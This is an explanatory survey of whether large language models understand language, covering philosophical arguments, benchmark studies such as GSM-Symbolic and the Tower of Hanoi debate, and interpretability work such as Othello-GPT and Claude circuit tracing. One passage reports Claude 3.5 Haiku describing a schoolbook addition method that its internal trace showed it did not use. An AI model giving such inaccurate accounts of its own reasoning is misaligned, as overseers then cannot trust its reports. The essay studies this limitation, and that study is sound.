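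Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defend a view they call bibliotechnism, which compares language models to technologies for passing on culture, such as libraries. On this view, a model's output is meaningful in a derivative way, as a photocopy of a letter is. They also point out a difficulty, which is that models can apparently coin names, for example for the parts of a picture they have just drawn out of keyboard characters. Nobody has used these names before, so the model cannot inherit their meaning from earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald's solution is to credit the model with beliefs and intentions if that best explains its behaviour. This may be correct, but it weakens the comparison with libraries, which have no intentions of their own.

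Even if inheritance works, it provides less than the grounding argument requires. The woman on the bus refers to Ouagadougou but understands almost nothing about it. Goldstein and Levinstein separate meaning from understanding with the case of a person who reads French sentences aloud phonetically without knowing any French. Whether the sentences are meaningful when she says them doesn't tell us what is in her mind. So this reply may well show that a model's words are about things, but not that the model understands them.

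Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, doubts that models inherit meaning at all. He imagines a model trained on grammatical but meaningless text. It would be just as fluent, so its fluency must come from statistical patterns rather than meaning. This shows that the training method doesn't guarantee meaning, but a child brought up among people who talked nonsense wouldn't learn much either. What the training text is about evidently affects the output, since a model trained on nonsense could not tell anyone how to stack a marble and a beach ball.

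### Meaning as a place in a web

The words "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meaning, though no one can point to justice and perpetual motion machines don't exist. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that such words get their meaning from their relations to other concepts. A perpetual motion machine is a machine, it would run forever without fuel, and anyone selling one is a fraud or mistaken. Text is full of evidence about relations like these, so a model could learn them from text alone. On this account, it isn't a problem that dictionary definitions are circular, because the meaning is in the relations between the words.

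One difficulty is that a pattern of relations may fit more than one thing. An underground map with the station names removed could fit two different cities if their lines crossed in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein note that structure alone may therefore fail to settle what a state represents, and suggest combining it with other conditions, such as a causal link. A causal link to one of the cities would make the map a map of that city.

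Millière and Buckner list several more objections. One is that if a concept's meaning depends on all its relations, then changing one belief threatens to change the meaning of every word a person uses. This is a serious problem for the theory, but it applies to people as much as to models. A more pointed objection is that it isn't clear that correlations between tokens amount to the roles in Block's original version of the theory, which are the roles concepts play in inference, between what a system senses and what it does. A model might have learned that "fraud" often appears near "perpetual motion machine" without having anything that works like the inference from one to the other. Whether it has depends partly on the model's internal workings, so the objection doesn't rule the theory out in advance.

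### Acquiring a function in post-training

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but biologists say its function is to pump, because that is why it is there. Some philosophers similarly argue that a state counts as a representation partly because of why it is there. Toads, for example, have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and it persisted through evolution because toads that had it caught more flies. On this view, the state's function is to register such objects, and it has gone wrong if it becomes active when there are none.

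Next-token prediction doesn't obviously give a model's internal states any function concerning the world, since their function might only be to keep track of words. According to Millière and Buckner, Mollo and Millière answer that post-training can give them such a function. When people rate a model's responses partly for factual accuracy, training favours internal states that help produce accurate answers. A state that persists for that reason has the function of carrying information about the world, and can misrepresent it.

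Schüle disagrees because he thinks such training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were. He points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities with meaning before developers trained them this way. Even if he is right, the training could still give those representations a function, because selection can give a state a function by preserving it unaltered. But the theory then has the odd consequence that two models could contain the same state and use it in the same way, yet it would represent Paris in one and only the word "Paris" in the other, because of how each had been trained.

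Raters can prefer an answer because it is true or because it sounds convincing. If they can't tell the difference, training on their ratings may give the model the function of sounding convincing. Training on checked tasks is less prone to this problem, since the answer to a mathematics problem has to be correct. Goldstein and Levinstein think pretraining already selects for tracking the world wherever this helps to predict text, so there is no need to wait for post-training.

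### "It only predicts the next word"

Probably the most common argument is that developers trained the model to predict the next word, so that is all it does, and predicting words is not understanding.

The first step is the redescription fallacy. Millière and Buckner report that Alex Grzankowski, Stephen Downes and Patrick Forber (2025) discuss it by comparing training with natural selection, much as Keller and Eisenmann do. Suppose the text is "The ball fell for 2.5 seconds, so it had travelled" and the next words give the distance. A model that contained something like EQUATION, the program that computes how far things fall, would assign more probability to the right number than one that had only learned which numbers are common after "travelled". Both models would still be predicting the next word, so describing them that way doesn't distinguish between them.

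The sceptics' conclusion may be true even if this argument for it is fallacious. Training a model to predict well also rewards shortcuts, so if a particular sum appears in enough textbooks, the model can lower its loss by memorising the answer. Reasoning from a system's design can also be sound. Millière and Buckner mention mathematical proofs that this type of network cannot solve certain problems unless it is modified or can write out intermediate steps. Nobody has produced a comparable proof about understanding, and it is hard to see how anyone could without first defining it.

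Krzanowski gives a stronger argument for scepticism than the claim that models "only" predict text. He argues that understanding something requires being committed to its truth and able to recognise one's own mistakes, and that a model is committed to nothing because at every stage it optimises probabilities and never evaluates whether a response is true. This describes pretraining accurately. It is less accurate about a model that developers have trained by running its code against tests and that corrects the code when a test fails. People can reasonably disagree about whether such a correction amounts to recognising a mistake or only to producing different code after an error message, and the training objective doesn't settle the question.

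### Thinking only about words

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang (2025) allow that a model might think, but argue that it could think only about words. As Millière and Buckner summarize it, the argument depends on the idea that thinking must be rational to count as thinking. All of a model's evidence concerns language, such as how probable the word "bananas" is in a given place. This evidence doesn't support conclusions about the fruit, so drawing them would be irrational, and any thoughts the model has must be about the word.

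Evidence about words often supports conclusions about things. Historians know a great deal about grain prices in places where only documents survive. The comparison isn't perfect, because a historian has independent knowledge of how documents come to be written and a model doesn't. Another problem with the argument is that it treats the word statistics as premises from which the model reasons. When we see a banana, vision starts from patterns of light on the retina. Those patterns are how information about the banana reaches us, and nobody concludes that we can see only our retinas or that we irrationally infer the banana from facts about light.

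Millière and Buckner think the argument is much weaker if models can have internal states that represent things outside language. A model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello also kept track of the board, which goes at least slightly beyond the lists. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that representing a board game is far from representing the world. But they would then need evidence about the internal states of real language models, and their argument would no longer settle the question without it.

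### Consciousness and a living body

The physicist Roger Penrose believes that understanding requires awareness. *Understanding without Consciousness*, by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, quotes him from a debate with the philosopher Emanuele Severino. Penrose said he didn't know what "intelligence", "understanding" and "consciousness" mean, only how they are connected. In ordinary usage, he said, intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires some awareness.

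Other philosophers and scientists, called biological naturalists, hold that consciousness depends on the detailed workings of living things, which use the same processes to handle information and to keep themselves alive. If they are right, and Penrose is right that understanding requires consciousness, then a nonliving language model isn't conscious and therefore understands nothing. This conclusion depends on both views. A biological naturalist who thinks that understanding is possible without consciousness can accept that language models understand, and someone who agrees with Penrose could think that a silicon system might one day be conscious.

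Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue against Penrose that understanding doesn't require experience. Their main example is the mathematical idea of a group, which Évariste Galois helped to create. Once he had defined it, many further facts about groups followed, whether or not any mathematician was ever conscious of them. They conclude that meaning has a structure of its own and that a system can work with this structure without experiencing anything. The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. It may show that facts about groups don't depend on anyone's awareness, but Penrose's claim was about what understanding them requires.

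The Chinese room is a poor guide to whether understanding requires consciousness, because the man inside it is conscious and still doesn't understand Chinese. Krzanowski makes the same observation about a person who consciously and deliberately copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. So consciousness isn't enough for understanding. It could still be necessary, just as being awake is necessary for driving well but isn't enough.

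No test of behaviour can decide between Penrose and his opponents, because they would agree about every result. If an unconscious system passed every test anyone could think of, Penrose would say that it behaves as if it understood, and the Sassoli de Bianchis would say that it understands.

Behaviour is also weak evidence of whether a system is conscious. Block recalls Hilary Putnam's imaginary "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and the equally imaginable perfect pretenders, who act as if they are in pain but feel nothing. Language models make the problem worse because they learn from vast numbers of human descriptions of feelings and could produce more whether or not they feel anything. In a survey that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and heavier users were more likely to do so.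 Most philosophers and cognitive scientists think current language models are unlikely to be conscious, but they base this on how the systems are built rather than on what they say.

Alan Turing thought that anyone who demanded consciousness as proof of thinking would be unable to conclude that anyone else thinks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher, has proposed that we "retire the idea of 'fake understanding'" until someone can tell it from the real kind. This is sensible advice for people designing tests, but it isn't an argument that real and fake understanding are the same, and someone who thinks understanding includes experience has no reason to treat it as one.

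## Testing understanding by what a model does

Developers test whether language models understand something much as teachers test students, by setting questions and marking the answers. They call a standard set of questions a benchmark. Scores are hard to interpret because a model can answer correctly without the ability that the questions are supposed to test, and can answer wrongly despite having it.

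### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, which is the underlying ability. A fluent English speaker with a sore throat performs badly, but her competence hasn't changed. Millière and Buckner apply the distinction to language models. They treat performance as evidence of competence, though further facts can overturn that inference.

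A model may score highly on a test because its training data contained the test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported signs of this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), where they compared models' results on two years of an American mathematics competition for high-school students. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, so the later questions were probably no harder, yet the models did worse on them. The researchers suggest that some of the 2024 questions, which had been in circulation for longer, had got into the training data.

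A model can also rely on a shallow cue, as BERT did with the word "not". To check for this, linguists give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that just matches the verb to the nearest noun will assign "is" the higher probability. Millière and Buckner report extensive evidence that modern models pass such tests. In one study, researchers trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other, and the models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. Contamination can't explain that result, because the researchers controlled the training text.

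Failures are hard to interpret too. In a classic test of whether children grasp that other people can have false beliefs, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, thinks it contains chocolate. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 could pass the original test but failed to recognise that she would now believe the bag contained popcorn, which looks as if it had memorised the test. But Keller and Eisenmann describe later work by Pi and colleagues, who examined models' errors on Ullman's tasks. Many of the errors came from not working out that a person can see through a transparent bag, and stating this explicitly removed many of them. The models may have been reasonably competent at reasoning about beliefs once they had the right information about what the person could see.

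Awkward formats can hide competence in the same way. If a marking program reads only what follows the words "final answer", a model that gives the right number in the middle of a sentence scores zero. A model that needs more room than the output limit allows also scores zero.

### Altering the questions

The usual remedy is to change the questions and see what happens to the score. A careful version of the procedure goes like this:

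1. Write new items and keep them off the internet. For one study of false beliefs, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty tasks from scratch. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.
2. Alter surface details that shouldn't matter, such as names, places and the order of the facts.
3. Alter the structure, so that the right answer changes. Ullman's transparent bag does this, as do the variants of the Monty Hall puzzle that Collins and Thorne used.
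4. Give people the same items. On another newly written set of tasks about beliefs, GPT-4 scored about 10 points below people, which is far more informative than its score alone.
5. Repeat the test. Software usually picks a model's tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday.

Suppose a model gets 92 of 100 original items right and 74 of 100 altered ones. The gap is 18 percentage points. Some of it could be luck, so we need its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if someone repeated the test with fresh items of the same kinds. Treating the two sets as independent, it is

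√(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 100) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5 points. The gap is about three and a half times as large as this, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8 to 28 points. Luck is therefore a poor explanation.

If each altered item is a version of an original one, the two sets aren't independent, and it is better to compare them pair by pair. Suppose the model gets 21 items right only in the original version and 3 right only in the altered version. The gap is still 18 points, but its standard error falls to about 4.6 points.

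A tester still has to rule out more mundane explanations. The altered items may be harder. If people's scores fall from 95 to 80 on the same items, difficulty probably accounts for 15 of the 18 points the model lost, and the other 3 could easily be chance. Difficulty explains almost nothing if people's scores only fall to 94. The new answer key may also contain mistakes, or some questions may reasonably be read in two ways.

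Even if the gap remains after all this, that doesn't mean the model had only memorised the originals. It got 74 altered items right, and memorised answers to the originals wouldn't have helped much with those.

### School mathematics with the details changed

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each by varying the names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that looks relevant but isn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models they tested.

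| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The weakest part of the researchers' case is their claim that performance declines when only the numbers change. GPT-4o's score barely changed when they altered both names and numbers, and o1-mini's rose slightly. Phi-3-mini's score fell by 4.3 points, but a score of 85 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Their significance test ignored this uncertainty by treating the score on the original questions as exact. They concede that the declines are not statistically significant under a different test, which Ivanova and colleagues recommend because it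 treats both scores as samples.

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o scored about 32 points lower on questions with irrelevant clauses than on those with only new names and numbers, and o1-preview scored about 15 points lower. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question beforehand helped only some of them.

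Subtracting the small kiwis seems to show a failure to understand the kiwi question, but other items are less clear. One asks how much more we spend on ten loaves than on ten muffins if we plan to donate some of each. Both o1 models left the donated food out of the calculation. A person might well do the same, since there seems to be no other reason to mention the donation. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with their own expectations of a grade-school student, not with students' actual scores, so it isn't clear how much people's scores would also decline.

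These results come from 2024 models, and the strongest of them lost much less accuracy than the weakest. Some later models have solved open problems in mathematics, so GPT-4o's 63% is a poor guide to how they would perform. They might still be misled by irrelevant details like the small kiwis, because ignoring a distraction is a different skill from finding a proof. A fair test would need new questions, since the templates are public and later models may have trained on them.

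### Defining a concept and using it

An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask, yet exams work fairly well on people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that they work because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

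"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions that only someone with the right concept could answer correctly. For a haiku, a correct definition might be enough. Whether a keystone works depends on how test-takers can go wrong. If language models can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, a model may answer the whole keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. GPT-4o, for example, clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it when completing a poem, and then correctly answered that its words didn't rhyme.

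The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time both at producing an example that met certain constraints and at editing one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

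A 40% failure rate is strong evidence against understanding only if people who can define a concept would do much better. Mancoridis and colleagues think people would, but they base this on the models' mistakes and did not test people. Many people who can define iambic pentameter would struggle to write a line of it. Some of the answers counted as correct are also debatable. For the psychological biases, models had to classify Reddit posts by people wondering whether they were overreacting, and expert opinion was the answer key.

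The formal definition is also too strict. It treats a model's interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and a single wrong mark makes the interpretation wrong. But a person who understands haikus will still occasionally miscount the syllables.

The researchers' test of consistency is more convincing because it doesn't need an answer key. They had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its output was an example. Guessing would produce contradictions 50% of the time. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, which is too often to be explained by occasional slips. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out reasoning before they answer, did so 2% of the time or less, so evidently not all language models are this inconsistent.

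But a model can be consistent and still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, produced both right and slightly wrong answers to them, and then graded those answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time, slightly worse than average. Written reasoning seems to have fixed the inconsistency but not these other failures, at least in the models of early 2025.

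### Puzzles that get longer

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, so five disks take at least 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Researchers can therefore make the task longer by adding disks, while keeping the rules the same.

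Shojaee and colleagues gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and analysed 25 attempts at each size. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. As the puzzles got longer, accuracy fell and then collapsed to nearly zero. Close to that point, the models started to write less reasoning, even though they were mostly well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

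Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection concerns a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, but Shojaee and colleagues scored the models as failing. This is a bad mistake, but it doesn't explain all the models' failures, because Claude also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

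Lawsen's other main objection is that the models ran into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve disks but not thirteen. Yet most models collapsed before nine disks, as Lawsen admits. Lawsen answers that the models cut their solutions short before they had to, and cites an output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves fifteen disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, they did very well, though in only a few trials. But that program is a standard exercise in programming courses, and the models had very likely seen it many times, so writing it out is weak evidence that they understood the puzzle.

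Ordinary slips can look like a collapse of reasoning on a graph, but they don't fit Claude's results. A solver who knows the method perfectly but gets one move in a thousand wrong would finish eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% and twelve disks less than 2%. For success to drop to 1% by nine disks, as Claude's did, the solver would have to get about one move in 110 wrong. That solver would also fail about a quarter of the time with five disks, which Claude hardly ever did.

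So a constant rate of slips doesn't fully explain the results. The models may have stopped early, or become more likely to lose their place as the list grew. Either would explain why the solution method didn't help, since the models would have had trouble carrying out the steps rather than finding them. Many people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, so a fair judgment of the models' understanding would need those people's scores for comparison.

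The dispute concerns models from the first half of 2025. An agent that can run code can now write a program, run it and output all 32,767 moves, but this workaround doesn't show whether the model could carry out the moves by itself.

### Taxi routes and orbits

Even when a model answers perfectly, it can be unclear what the model has learned. Keyon Vafa has led two studies of this problem using small networks.

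In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes they had constructed between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Given two intersections, the networks found valid routes and usually the shortest one. The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' predictions. It looked little like Manhattan and, as Chen and colleagues point out, contained impossible streets.

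One of the measures behind this result uses two routes and a continuation that is legal after only one of them. A network that tracks its location correctly should give the continuation a probability above 1% after that route and below 1% after the other. A network can fail this test often and still navigate well, because a good route requires only a good choice at each intersection along it and doesn't test what the network would predict elsewhere.

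Later researchers have improved on the original networks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that using 48 layers instead of 12 helped substantially, while widening the layers helped very little. But the paper also changed the test so that no route required longer planning than the training routes had, to avoid mistaking bad planning for a bad map. This is sensible, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of 2024. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) kept to 12 layers and changed the training method instead. The incoherent map was evidently still a problem in April 2026, though it seems to depend a good deal on how one builds and trains the network.

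The other study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by Vafa and colleagues, tested whether a network that predicts the paths of planets had discovered Newton's law of gravity. Under this law, two bodies attract each other with a force F = GmM/r², where m and M are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network on orbits, and its predictions were highly accurate. They then gave it a small amount of new information about forces and looked at how it extrapolated, a method they call an inductive bias probe. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, its extrapolations should lean towards Newton's law, but the formula they found to fit its force predictions was nonsensical.

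*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this with the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them as the result of a force. Chen and colleagues note that, on one model-based view, Newton's laws provide the deeper understanding because one can derive Kepler's laws from them. The network may have had something like Kepler's understanding. *From Kepler to Newton* examines why the force law did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and argues that a network's inductive biases, its leanings towards some patterns over others, guide which world model it learns. If so, training a network to predict does not inevitably lead to this failure.

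Vafa and colleagues also found that models that scored higher on their probes performed better after further training on new tasks that depended on the same underlying structure. A bad world model is therefore likely to hurt performance eventually. This matters even to a supporter of an ability-based account, who might otherwise not care what law is implicit in a network that predicts orbits well.

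All these networks are tiny by current standards. The one with 48 layers has 88 million weights and learned only from routes. The studies show that a network can predict accurately and still have an incoherent world model. They don't show whether this is true of Claude or ChatGPT, whose training data includes text about Newton and Manhattan.

### Games without instructions

Any fixed set of questions becomes less useful over time because developers start training on similar material. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that this can happen even to carefully constructed tests, citing earlier versions of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. The new version replaces static puzzles with small interactive environments, like video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the environment behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The score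 depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so getting through by trial and error earns little. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the design as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

In March 2026 its designers believed it was the only general test of agents that models hadn't saturated, meaning it could still distinguish better systems from worse ones. Claims like this go out of date quickly. Keller and Eisenmann recall that early language models scored close to 100% on two popular language tests much sooner than expected. Researchers responded with harder tests, and newer models soon saturated those too.

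A model needs a harness to play these games, so a score measures the combination of the two, which Chen and colleagues would call an embedded system. The harness can matter a lot in a long game, where observations pile up. If it drops the observation that revealed what a switch does, the model wastes actions finding out again. A low score may therefore reflect poor context management rather than an inability to work out the game.

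A harness can contribute to results that we would like to credit to the model, so anyone comparing two models should run both in the same harness. But a company deciding whether to use a model with its developer's own software may find a score with that software more relevant.

Memorised answers are of little use in an environment a system has never encountered. If a language model handles such an environment as efficiently as people do, that is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat familiar solutions. The evidence is weaker if developers have trained the model on many similar games.

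### What behaviour can establish

On an ability-based account, if a system can learn the rules of unfamiliar games as efficiently as people can, it understands those games, whatever is going on inside it. It is harder to say how far the ability extends. Success in hundreds of small games doesn't obviously carry over to running a hospital ward. Testing with altered questions helps to find the limits, and the kiwi questions revealed one in the models of 2024.

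On a model-based account of understanding, behaviour is better evidence against a particular internal model than for one. If a network's predictions imply impossible streets, the network isn't reliably using an accurate map. Good predictions are weaker evidence that it is, since LOOK-UP and EQUATION can give identical answers for the times in LOOK-UP's table. A table becomes less plausible as a model correctly answers a wider and stranger range of questions, but many internal procedures other than the one a researcher has in mind could still produce the same answers.

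Supporters of model-based accounts can't ignore performance either. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say this person understands the law.

If understanding also requires the right causal history, a system's answers are only indirect evidence of where its abilities came from, and its training data is better evidence. If understanding requires subjective experience, even a perfect score on every test in this section would not help settle whether the system understands.

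## Testing understanding by what happens inside a model

Researchers can record every number inside a language model while it answers a question, change some of those numbers and run the model again. They can do this only very crudely with a living brain. If understanding depends on what is inside a system, these experiments give much more direct evidence of it than a test score does, provided that someone can work out what the numbers represent.

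### When an internal state represents something

Engineers often call an internal state a representation if it correlates with some feature of the input. Philosophers usually require more, and Millière and Buckner report that philosophers' theories of representation have converged on two conditions.

The information condition requires the state to carry reliable information about the thing it represents. A bruise on an apple meets this condition because it carries information about how roughly someone handled the apple, but the apple does nothing with that information. The use condition therefore requires the system to rely on the information, so altering the state should change the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the state is supposed to represent.

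A representation must also be capable of being wrong. If the toad's fly-detecting state represented whatever activates it, it would represent flies or bees and could never be mistaken, so theories of representation often appeal to a state's function. Experiments alone can't establish what that function is, but once a theory specifies it, they can show whether a model's errors come from a state that has the wrong value.

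### Singular and plural

A model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" gives "are" a higher probability than "is". This may be because it represents the subject as plural. Millière and Buckner use this hypothesis to show how to test claims about what happens inside a model.

Researchers run the model on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and record its activity at one layer. They then train a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which calculates

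w · x + b,

where x is the list of numbers recorded from the model, w is an equally long list of weights and b is a constant. A positive result counts as "plural". Real activity consists of thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, 0.8 and −0.3, and that training had set w to (2, 1) and b to −0.5. The result would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, so the probe would classify the subject as plural. If it is usually right about new sentences, the activity carries the information.

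It is easy to train a probe to detect the wrong thing. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a probe meant to detect politicians. If the contrasting examples don't mention any people, the probe may learn to detect people instead.

Even a perfect probe shows only that a model's activity contains the information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers make a causal intervention: they erase or change the information while leaving the rest of the activity alone. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased information about whether words were singular or plural, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a more specific test. After "I ate these", a model should rate "apples" as more likely than "apple". If changing its representation of "these" from plural to singular reverses that order, that is good evidence that the model was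 using the representation. Many kinds of damage could make a model worse at grammar, but few would specifically make the singular more likely.

Researchers can use the same tools to examine mistakes. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe classifies the subject as plural, and shifting the model's activity towards the singular makes it write "is", the model probably went wrong because it misrepresented the subject. If the probe classifies the subject as singular, the error probably arose later in the process.

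These experiments show that models represent grammar, which concerns how words relate to one another, but not that models represent anything the words describe.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds a given square.

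Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3" and published the results in 2023. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the researchers checked that it hadn't just memorised games by withholding from training every game that began with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games. The network still produced legal moves in those games.

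Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes made many errors, but more complex probes, which were small neural networks, had an error rate of only 1.7%.

This result alone doesn't show that the network represented the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe could learn the rules during its own training, recover the moves from the network's activity, and compute the board position from them. The more powerful the probe, the more serious this worry is.

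Neel Nanda and colleagues made the worry much less serious by looking for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white discs. Linear probes could then read the whole board almost perfectly. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it could hardly be working out a game of Othello itself.

The interventions are stronger evidence. When researchers changed the network's representation of a disc from black to white, it produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. So the network used its representation of the board to choose moves, and it had learned that representation only from lists of moves.

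In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that the network arrives at its moves through a large collection of local rules. One rule updates certain squares only if someone has played A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons act as a clock and make edge moves more likely late in the game. Nanda's group had already noticed that the network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules work well enough when few squares are empty.

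Whether the network still has a world model depends on how much the term requires. Millière and Buckner's minimal definition requires internal states that mirror the structure of a domain and on which the system's success depends. The network still meets this definition despite its local rules, because editing its internal board changed its moves as predicted. A stricter definition requires the representation to respect all the game's rules consistently, and the network fails it, as the taxi network did with its impossible streets. A clerk could keep a mostly accurate stock record by following hundreds of special-case rules, some of which conflict, without understanding the principle behind the record. The local rules therefore count more against the claim that the network understands how Othello works than against the claim that it represents the board.

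Othello-GPT is based on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and is now mainly of historical interest. Beckmann and Queloz compare it to a fruit fly in biology. They mention a 2025 study by Yuan and Søgaard that found strikingly similar boards inside larger and newer models. However, Othello has only three possible states per square and no hidden information. The experiments show that predicting text can lead a network to represent what the text is about, but not that a commercial model keeps track of a hospital ward or a court case in the same way.

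### Tracing answers through Claude

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that connected a patient's symptoms with pre-eclampsia, produces a single answer. They broke the model's activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and graphed which features strengthened or weakened others between the prompt and the answer. They then suppressed or replaced features to check the graph.

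In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that change. The graph also contained such a link, so the model apparently used both routes at once.

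Haiku also used several methods at once to add 36 and 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one mechanism estimated the sum at roughly 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and a third that its last two digits were 95. The rough estimate and the final digit would almost be enough to give the answer, since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace showed no such procedure. Haiku had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do it separately, by whatever method reduced its prediction errors. This doesn't make Haiku less competent at addition, since most people couldn't say how they know that 3 and 5 make 8 either. But a model's fluent account of how it reached an answer is poor evidence of how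 it did so, even when the answer is right.

The researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples were successes. The Dallas trace shows that Haiku can reason in two steps, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a newer method that has produced success rates over many questions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The method is meant to find concepts a model is using but hasn't written down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the small part of brain activity that a person has access to, which includes a plan to go shopping but not the activity that adjusts posture.

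The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect what the model writes, now or later. If h is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer, the researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over a thousand varied prompts. Multiplying a layer's activity by J, and then applying the model's usual last step for turning activity into words, gives a ranked list of words. These are the words that such activity tends to make the model write across many contexts. The averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to mention spiders from whatever the activity happens to be doing in one sentence.

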